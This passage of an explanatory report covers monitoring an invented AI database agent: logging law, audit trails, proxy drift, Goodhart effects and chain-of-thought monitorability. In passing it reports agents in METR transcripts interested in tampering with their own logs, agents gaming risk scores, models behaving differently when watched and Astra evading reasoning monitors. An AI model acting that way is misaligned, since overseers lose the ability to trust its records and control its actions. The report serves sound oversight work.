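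The record should include each window's chance of selection, which is needed to weight the results. Without weights, three bad windows in 1,500 reviews would give an estimate of about 20 misses a day, which is too high because the firm deliberately favored riskier windows for review. A program should draw the windows at random so that neither the agent nor a reviewer who prefers easy cases can influence the choice.

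The firm still knows little about the second group. It has found no bad windows in 300 reviews there, but there could still be up to 95 misses a day. These would be the worst kind of miss, since the monitor would have rated the windows safe with high confidence. The firm should therefore keep sampling this group. It could also give windows that delete data a higher chance of selection, whatever their estimate. The reviewed windows can later help the firm notice if the proxies have stopped tracking the risk.

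Fifty reviews a day take more than eight hours, so the firm would need another full-time reviewer. A smaller firm could review fewer windows, but it would take longer to learn its miss rate.

### Logging duties in the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act requires logs for high-risk systems. It distinguishes between the provider, which develops a system or has it developed and puts it on the market or into service, and the deployer, which uses it. The EU AI Act's *Article 12* covers the system's design, the EU AI Act's *Article 19* the provider's logs, and the European Commission's *Article 26* page summarises the deployer's duties:

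| Article | Duty |
|---|---|
| 12 | The system must be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime |
| 19 | The provider must keep the logs under its control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months |
| 26 | The deployer must monitor the system, keep logs for at least six months, and report risks and incidents to the provider and authorities |

Other EU or national law can change the retention period, especially data protection law.

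Article 12 requires the logs to record events relevant to identifying risks and substantial changes to the system, and to monitoring it in use. It sets a detailed minimum only for systems that identify people remotely from biometric data. Their logs must show when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, which input led to a match, and who verified the result.

These duties have been postponed along with the human oversight rule. They begin on 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in the regulated products covered by Annex I. The amending law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), cites delays in preparing technical standards as one reason compliance had become harder than expected. *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas, explains that the new schedule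 covers the part of the Act that contains all three articles.

Even if the articles don't apply to the invented database agent, six months is a useful minimum for its owner, though it may be too short. If a customer discovers after eight months that their order history is missing, the firm will want the record of the window in which the agent deleted it.

A firm could also keep every required log and still be unable to show that its monitor worked. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* objects that Article 12 doesn't specify which records would settle a claim about an agent, or who should write them. Article 12 also doesn't mention a critical value or a review of silent cases.

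### The Singapore Consensus

The companion report to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* recommends more than the AI Act requires, but it isn't law. Under its auditability principle, authorised parties must be able to reconstruct and verify an agent's decisions and actions, both during a task and afterwards. It recommends that developers log inputs, the tools an agent uses, the results, and the agent's reasoning, including rejected plans. Firms that use the agent should protect the logs against tampering and set up alerts based on them. Users should also be able to inspect what the agent did for them.

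A second principle, runtime assurance, covers whether an agent in use still has the properties that people checked before approving it. An agent can change without a software update because it accumulates memories and reads new material. The report recommends saving the agent's memory at intervals so that people can restore an earlier state. This is one reason the invented record includes the agent's memory version. The report also says that monitoring must run independently of the agent and not rely on the agent's own account, which fits with the experiment on 28 false or missing entries.

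### How much to keep

The strongest argument for fuller logs is that nobody knows in advance what an investigator will need. METR needed the time of each action, which the transcripts lacked. But every additional item logged can expose private data, cost money or help an attacker.

For the invented agent, which deletes customers' records when they ask, the audit trail conflicts directly with privacy. If the trail keeps the full command and the deleted record, the firm still holds the data it promised to erase, but removing the entry would break the hash chain. *aiAuthZ* avoids this by encrypting the sensitive content and computing each entry's hash from a short digest of the content and the decision, not from the encrypted copy. The firm can later erase the encrypted copy and add an entry recording the erasure without breaking the chain.

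After the erasure, an outsider can confirm that the monitor made the decision but can't repeat any calculation that used the erased content. The firm should therefore store readings such as "41,200 records" and "nine days" separately from customers' names. A plain digest of a name protects it poorly, because anyone can compute digests of likely names and compare them. Including a secret value in the digest calculation prevents this, provided the firm erases that value along with the content.

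Basic records take little storage. If each one is two kilobytes, the invented firm's 10,000 windows fill 20 megabytes a day, or less than four gigabytes in six months. Copies of the database for reruns would take far more space.

Reading the logs can cost much more than storing them. METR estimates that it used about $400,000 in credits for AI models to analyse the records of the Hugging Face incident. The records were far too long for three people to read in six days, so they delegated most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the attack. The model made errors that they did not notice for some time, including missing a large amount of data for a draft chart. Fuller logs are therefore less useful if nobody can search them reliably. For the invented firm, a short record in a fixed format for every window is more useful than a long transcript that only another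 AI model will read.

Attackers also target logs, which can contain passwords, customer data and the exact critical value. An agent that could read the critical value could learn how to stay just inside the limit. Agents may also try to change the logs. In METR's transcripts, at least 20% of agents expressed clear interest in tampering with their own records, because they believed an automated scorer would read them. The invented firm's agent should have no access to the audit trail. The monitor should be able to add entries but not change old ones, and the few people who can read the encrypted content should leave an entry each time they do.

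## When the proxy and the risk come apart

The invented firm's calibration table describes the agent that ran in its tests. Suppose the supplier updates the agent's language model, and the new version is about three times as likely to destroy data at any given score. The agent still queues commands of the usual size and the backups still run every night, so the monitor computes the same estimates. But half a unit of *B* corresponds to a factor of about three in risk, so every estimate is now 0.5 too high.

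This is proxy drift, a change in the relation between a proxy and the hidden risk after the monitor's calibration. If the estimates still have an error of 0.3, this is what happens to a window whose estimate is exactly at the critical value:

| Critical value | Chance the window is past the limit, before the update | After the update |
|---|---|---|
| 0.69 (agent keeps working after an alarm) | about 1% | about 26% |
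| 0.52 (agent pauses at once) | about 4% | about 47% |

The firm's dashboard looks unchanged, with the monitor still escalating about 109 windows a day. More of those windows are real cases, which an attentive administrator may notice, but the monitor also misses more cases, in windows that nobody reviews.

### Faulty and stale signals

Sometimes a reading doesn't measure what people think it does. On 28 March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partially melted. The NRC's *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident* calls this the most serious accident in US commercial nuclear power history, although its small radioactive releases had no detectable effects on health.

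At Three Mile Island in 1979, a relief valve on top of the pressurizer, a tank connected to the reactor's cooling system, opened as intended when the pressure rose. It stuck open when the pressure fell, and coolant escaped. The President's Commission that investigated the accident found that a light in the control room showed only that the valve had received a signal to close, not whether it had closed. The plant had installed this misleading proxy after the valve stuck open a year earlier.

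The operators also had no instrument that showed the coolant level in the core. According to the NRC, they judged it by the level in the pressurizer, which was high, so they assumed that coolant covered the core. But coolant was flowing out of the core through the pressurizer, so the level there could be high while the core was losing water. The operators then took actions that made things worse. The President's Commission concluded that equipment failures, poor training and wrong decisions together turned what should have been a minor incident into the accident.

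The two proxies failed for different reasons. The light never measured the valve's position, and a test on any ordinary day could have revealed this. The pressurizer level was probably a fair guide in normal operation and became misleading only when the leak was at the top of the pressurizer. Testing the level gauge would not have revealed this problem, because the gauge could be accurate even when the inference from it was wrong.

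The invented firm uses the age of the newest backup that has passed a restore test. This measures a result, so it avoids the first mistake, which the firm would make if it counted a backup as complete when the backup program received its instructions. But if the program that reports restore tests crashes, the monitor may keep using the outdated reading "passed, one day old" for weeks.

A stale signal often shows up as a value that stops changing. The firm should store the time of every measurement and have the monitor treat a missing or old reading as the worst possible one. It can also deliberately remove a backup from the test system and check that the reading changes.

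### A changed agent, task mix or user population

An accurate signal can still stop tracking the risk, as it did after the update that made the agent three times as dangerous. New tasks can also cause this, as in the windows with the new table format, and so can a new group of customers. Suppose the firm buys a competitor whose contracts exist only in its database. Deleting 100 of these records would give the usual reading but could do much more permanent damage.

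All of this shows up only in the loss rate at a given score, not in the proxies, so the firm has to check that rate whenever it knows that something has changed. It should refuse automatic updates, test each new version on the copy of the database first, and give new tasks and new groups of customers their own rows in the calibration table until it has shown that separate rows aren't needed.

An agent might also change without an update, as its memory fills with its own earlier work. Marín and Chaudhary argue that this kind of degradation matters within hundreds of operations. They cite Rath's *Agent Drift* (2026), in which all 847 workflows were simulated and no running agents were observed. The citation appears under a heading about observed data, though Marín and Chaudhary's own wording acknowledges the simulation.

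In Rath's simulation, drift became detectable after a median of 73 interactions, and the task success rate was 50.6% in drifted systems, compared with 87.3% in stable ones. These numbers follow from the simulation's assumptions, so they can't show how fast real agents drift. This is easy to overlook because Rath's limitations section refers to data from financial services and to observation windows of up to 18 months. The comparison is also partly circular, because Rath sorts systems into stable and drifted ones with an index that includes the rate of human intervention, and then reports that the drifted ones needed more human intervention.

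Marín and Chaudhary's other source is a two-week trial in which researchers attacked live agents and documented eleven failures. The trial is better evidence that agents fail, but it provides little evidence about gradual drift in ordinary work. Rath's proposed mechanism is still plausible, because an agent's output becomes part of its later input and a small bad habit can reinforce itself. The invented firm can test this by running long jobs on its test copy and comparing loss rates between early and late windows that have the same score. If the late windows are riskier, the firm can clear the agent's memory more often.

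### Extreme readings

Goodhart's law concerns what happens when somebody tries to improve the proxy, whereas the causes so far can arise even if nobody does. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, define a Goodhart effect as a collapse, caused by optimisation, of the statistical relation between a goal and its proxy. They distinguish regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial variants. Selecting cases by their proxy readings is enough to produce the first two.

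The regressional variant comes from measurement error. If the proxy equals the goal plus random noise, a case with a very good reading probably has both a good true value and a lucky error. Suppose the invented agent drafts ten plans for each job, and the firm's software runs the plan with the highest estimated *B*. If all ten plans have the same true barrier and the estimates scatter around it with a standard deviation of 0.3, the highest estimate is 0.46 too high on average. That is almost as large as the error from the agent update, even though the agent has not changed. Manheim and Garrabrant point out that every inexact measure has this effect. The firm can correct for it by estimating the chosen plan's risk again from signals it did not use to choose the plan.

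In the extremal variant of Goodhart's law, the relation between the proxy and the risk changes outside the observed range. Manheim and Garrabrant's example is a wind gauge that reads too low in winds stronger than it was designed for. Anyone who had learned how much damage to expect from a given reading would underestimate the damage from such winds.

Extreme readings are easier to miss when they look reassuring. For the invented firm, the best possible backup age is close to zero, but a backup made just after the agent has corrupted a table also gives that reading. The backup passes its restore test but restores the corrupted table. The remedy is to escalate any reading outside the range covered by the tests, however good it looks.

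### Pressure to improve the proxy

The causal variant occurs when someone acts on the proxy or on something connected to it. In the simplest case, they change only the measurement, as when a teacher raises students' grades without teaching them anything. The heart drugs in CAST similarly suppressed extra beats without preventing deaths.

The adversarial variant involves people or systems with goals of their own. Manheim and Garrabrant include Campbell's law here: the more an organisation uses an indicator to make decisions, the more people will corrupt it. They also retell the supposed history of the cobra bounty in colonial India, where people bred cobras to collect the reward for dead ones.

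Suppose the invented firm pays its database team a bonus for keeping escalations low. The team could earn it by testing more backups, which actually reduces the risk, or by testing only the smallest tables, which are quick to restore. Either method would lower the recorded backup age.

Training can put the same pressure on a proxy. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) studies language models trained to get high scores from another model. It gives a hypothetical case in which longer answers tend to be better because informative answers are longer. The scoring model may then learn to reward length, and training a language model to raise its score produces longer answers of the same quality. If the invented firm's supplier trained the agent to avoid escalations, the agent might learn to work more safely, or to do the same work in smaller commands.

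In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) distinguish a weak form of the law, in which pushing a measure too far is useless for the goal, from a strong form, in which it is harmful. They prove that the outcome depends on the tail of the distribution of the gap between the measure and the goal, meaning how often very large gaps occur. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) adds that, in this earlier work, the outcome depends on how thick that tail is relative to the tail of the goal itself.

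If every command's score is wrong by a similar small amount, an agent under pressure to keep its score low gains little from the errors. But suppose the score counts a script as one changed record even when the script empties a table. The agent can then lower its score far more by using such a script than by reducing the risk, and a thorough search will find this option. The firm should therefore find and block commands whose effects the score cannot measure before it works on small errors elsewhere.

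When a proxy is gamed, it usually improves while a separate measure of the risk stays the same or gets worse. An unexplained improvement therefore needs as much investigation as an unexplained decline. It is better still to keep the proxy out of bonuses and training, and to reward independently measured outcomes instead.

A system may also behave differently when it can tell it is being monitored. If it does, readings taken during monitoring are weaker evidence of how it behaves the rest of the time.

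### Written reasoning as a proxy

Many language models write out a chain of thought, a text in which they work through a task before they act. A monitor can read this text for signs that the model intends harm. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025), a position paper by researchers at several AI companies and institutes, calls this a new and fragile opportunity.

They give two reasons why the text is informative. First, nearly all leading models are Transformers, which pass information through a fixed number of layers for each word fragment. A longer sequence of reasoning steps has to go through the written text, which serves as working memory. Because models learn from human writing, people can by default read the models' text. Second, models often write down their reasoning even when they don't need to.

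A model's habit of writing out its reasoning is weaker support for monitoring, because the model can leave out reasoning that it doesn't need to write. Korbak and colleagues warn that some dangerous actions require little reasoning, and that harmless-looking text can create a false sense of safety. Deleting a table takes one short command, so the invented firm could not rely on written reasoning alone, even if the relation between that reasoning and the risk never changed.

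The relation may well change. Korbak and colleagues describe four ways in which this could happen:

- **More training on outcomes.** If training rewards correct answers however the model reaches them, nothing keeps its reasoning readable.
- **Direct supervision.** Developers may reward reasoning for being short or inoffensive, after which it may reflect the model's decisions less faithfully.
- **Indirect pressure.** Training the final answers to please people can also change the reasoning, because the same parts of the model produce both.
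- **New architectures.** Some designs let a model do more of its reasoning internally, without writing it down.

The second and third are Goodhart effects: pressure to improve how the text looks weakens its connection with what the model does.

#### What OpenAI reported about Astra

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (September 2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes the tests. Astra performed tasks, and a second model answered a question about what Astra had done, such as whether a planted hint had influenced Astra's answer. OpenAI compared the second model's answers with known correct ones and combined its rates of correctly detecting a behavior and correctly ruling it out into one score.

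| What the monitor could read | Astra's score compared with Sol's |
|---|---|
| Reasoning only | Lower at most lengths, with a smaller gap when the reasoning is longer |
| Actions and final answers only | Higher |
| Everything | Lower at most lengths |

Most of the gap in the first row came from Astra's shorter reasoning, which often omitted or weakened the evidence the monitor needed. In some tests, the gap largely closed when OpenAI compared texts of equal length. But in the tests of destructive actions, which are the harm the invented firm worries about, Astra remained harder to monitor even at equal length.

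The better result for actions is less encouraging than it looks. In one test, both models leaked confidential figures, and Astra scored higher because it hid the leak less well.

This is a real case of a model update changing a proxy. A firm that had calibrated a monitor on Sol's reasoning and then switched to Astra would probably have seen fewer warnings for the same behaviour.

OpenAI also measured how well models can control their own reasoning when told to, for example by avoiding certain words. At lengths of about 1,000 tokens (word fragments), Astra followed such instructions in 60.9% of cases and Sol in 16.1%. OpenAI is quite confident that changes in Astra's architecture did not cause the increase. The experts interviewed by Fortune (2026) were worried about Astra's use of looped Transformers, which pass information through the same layers repeatedly. They feared that other companies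 would take the technique further, until people could no longer follow a model's reasoning at all.

OpenAI stresses that its findings come largely from tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring, and that Astra behaves better than Sol overall. The first point is only partly reassuring, because the comparison in the table comes from tests without such instructions. On the second point, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol in a simulation with more than 54,000 coding tasks. If the monitor that raised those flags relied on written reasoning, some of the decrease could be because Astra is harder to monitor. OpenAI has other evidence that Astra behaves better, and it advises reading its alignment results together with the limits of its monitoring.

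OpenAI concludes that developers need ways to audit models beyond reading their reasoning. It also says it will not accept a further decline beyond some limit without new evidence that its models behave well in unfamiliar situations.

### Interventions that hide the outcomes

A monitor that works well distorts the data used to recalibrate it. Manheim and Garrabrant describe a regulator who uses a model of wind speeds to choose sites for windmills. The model is correct at first, but it no longer holds once there are many windmills on those sites, because they slow the wind.

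In the invented firm's tests, 2% of high-scoring windows ended in a loss, which gives a *B* of −0.30. In live operation, the monitor escalates these windows to reviewers. If the reviewers prevent nine out of ten losses, the live records show a loss rate of only 0.2%. Recalibrating the monitor with these records would give the high band a *B* of 0.70, above the critical value of 0.52. The monitor would then stop escalating the most dangerous windows because reviewers had been preventing most of the losses.

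Marín and Chaudhary describe a loop in the opposite direction. When a monitor has little data about a group of people, it may set strict thresholds for them. It then blocks more of their actions and records more anomalies, which seem to justify the strict thresholds.

The warning sign is a loss rate that falls only in the bands where people intervene. The firm should calibrate only on windows in which no one intervened, and measure the high band on the test copy. Randomly reviewing windows in which the monitor did not call a human helps with the lower bands.

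### Detecting drift

The easiest check is to watch the inputs. A program compares this week's distribution of scores, command types or customer groups with the distribution in the tests, and reports any large difference. This detects changes in the inputs, whether or not they are harmful. In December, address corrections might double without affecting the risk. After the agent update, the risk tripled while the inputs looked the same. *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (2021) argues that a warning should ignore harmless shifts and respond only to a significant rise in risk. Watching inputs is still useful for deciding when to run more demanding checks.

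#### Disagreement between proxies

Two proxies that measure the risk in different ways should roughly agree. Suppose the firm has a second estimate of *B*, based on a trial run of the queued commands, with errors that are independent of the first estimate's and equally large. The difference between the two estimates then has a standard deviation of 0.42. If the update affects only the first estimate, the shift of 0.5 is hard to see in a single window. Averaging the difference over 100 windows, which the agent completes in about 15 minutes, reduces the standard deviation to 0.042, and the shift is nearly 12 times that.

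Comparing two proxies reveals drift only if the cause doesn't affect both equally. If both use the same list of backups, an error in the list changes them together. Disagreement also doesn't show which proxy is wrong, so until someone finds out, the monitor should use the lower estimate. The Astra results support keeping proxies of different kinds, since monitoring based on reasoning became harder while monitoring based on actions became easier.

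#### Test cases with known answers

The firm can plant test cases to check both the signals and the agent, but the two need different cases. Replaying a recorded dangerous window tests whether the monitor still reads and scores it correctly. It doesn't test an updated agent, because the old agent issued the commands in the recording. To test the new version, the firm has to give it the same jobs and let it run on the copy of the database.

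The high score band is the best place to start testing, because losses are most frequent there. In 200 high-scoring test windows, the firm would expect 4 losses from the old agent and about 13 from the new one. If it treats nine or more losses as a sign of drift, it would wrongly suspect an unchanged agent about 2% of the time and detect the threefold increase about 89% of the time. In 200 middle-band windows, it would expect less than one loss from either version and learn almost nothing. Testing only the high band assumes that the update affected all bands, so a good result there does not rule out drift in the others.

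#### Combining human and machine labels

Test jobs may not resemble live work, so the firm also needs to check live windows. Careful checks by people are expensive, and a language model's judgements are cheap but may be biased. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, combine the two:

1. **Label many cases by machine.** The average gives a first estimate of how often the system fails.
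2. **Correct the estimate with true labels.** The machine also labels a few cases that have true labels, and the monitor adds the average difference to the first estimate.
3. **Compare the result with the original risk.** The monitor raises an alarm when the lowest plausible average risk since monitoring began exceeds the highest plausible original risk by more than a chosen tolerance.

Suppose a language model finds that the invented agent deleted data without a second copy in 4% of 2,000 windows. People check another 200 windows chosen at random and find such deletions in 5% of them, while the language model found them in only 3%. The corrected estimate is

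4% + (5% − 3%) = 6%.

The correction makes the estimate right on average even if the machine's labels are poor. Better machine labels narrow the uncertainty, so the alarm can come sooner. The method also uses recent data to adjust how much it relies on the machine.

Zhang and colleagues tested this with one true label and 15 machine-labelled cases at each step. In one test, an image classifier received increasingly noisy pictures, and in the other, a small language model received harder questions from step 200 onward.

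| Test | Risk passes the tolerated level | Alarm with true labels only | Alarm with both kinds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images | Step 600 | about step 800 | about step 760 |
| Questions | Step 280 | about step 530 | about step 500 |

The machine labels shortened the delay before the alarm by about a fifth for images and an eighth for questions. An existing method that uses no true labels raised no alarm during the image test. For the question-answering model, the alarm came at step 509 on average with labels from the weakest of five machine labellers, and at step 450 with labels from the strongest.

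These gains are useful but modest, and the delay is still long. In the question test, the monitor needed about 220 true labels after the risk had passed the tolerated level, which would take the invented firm more than four days at 50 reviews a day. Zhang and colleagues also generally allowed a 25% chance of a false alarm per run, and a stricter limit would lengthen the delay. Actual data losses are so rare that nearly all true labels would be the same, so the firm should apply the method to a more common warning sign, such as deletions without a second copy.

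Averaging risk over the whole period since monitoring began also delays the alarm. Suppose the tolerated level is 1.5 times the agent's original risk, and the agent becomes three times as risky after 300 days at that original level. The average then takes another 100 days to reach the tolerated level. The firm should therefore restart the average after every update to the agent.

Banerjee and Raju point out that this kind of alarm doesn't identify the source of the risk. The firm still has to work out whether the signal, the agent, the tasks or somebody's incentives changed, because each change requires a different repair.

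### Responding to drift

The quickest response is to raise the critical value. If the firm knows that its estimates are 0.5 too high, it can raise the value from 0.52 to 1.02. This restores the original protection, but the middle score band, which has an estimate of 1.00, then falls below the critical value. A fifth of the firm's original test windows were in that band. If even a tenth of live windows are, the administrator would receive about 1,000 more cases a day. Raising the value is therefore suitable only as a short-term response to a small shift of known size.

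If the shift is large or its size is unknown, the firm should restrict the agent. It can remove the agent's permission to delete records but let it keep correcting addresses, or go back to the previous version. Korbak and colleagues similarly suggest that developers might prefer an earlier version of a model if its reasoning becomes harder to monitor during training. In Marín and Chaudhary's design, the component that tightens limits can always stop the agent completely, so it never runs out of stricter options. For the invented firm, a full stop also delays deletions that customers have requested, so it can't last indefinitely.

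The firm then recalibrates by repeating its tests with the new agent and replacing the table. It should find a *B* of about 0.50 for the middle band and −0.80 for the high band. The estimates are right again, but the agent is still three times as dangerous as the old version. The middle band is now just below the critical value of 0.52, so the administrator gets the same large number of cases as after raising the critical value to 1.02. If the firm can't review them all, it should keep the old version or make the work safer.

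Recalibration works once the change is over. If staff or the agent are still adapting to the proxy, a new table will be out of date as soon as they adapt again, so the firm has to retire the proxy. The firm should also retire a proxy that no longer separates safe windows from dangerous ones, because no choice of critical value can fix that. It should write down the criterion for retirement in advance, such as a high-band loss rate that is no longer clearly above the middle band's, so that nobody has to argue for dropping a familiar measure during an incident. The firm has to calibrate the replacement before relying on it, and until then the administrator has to approve every deletion.
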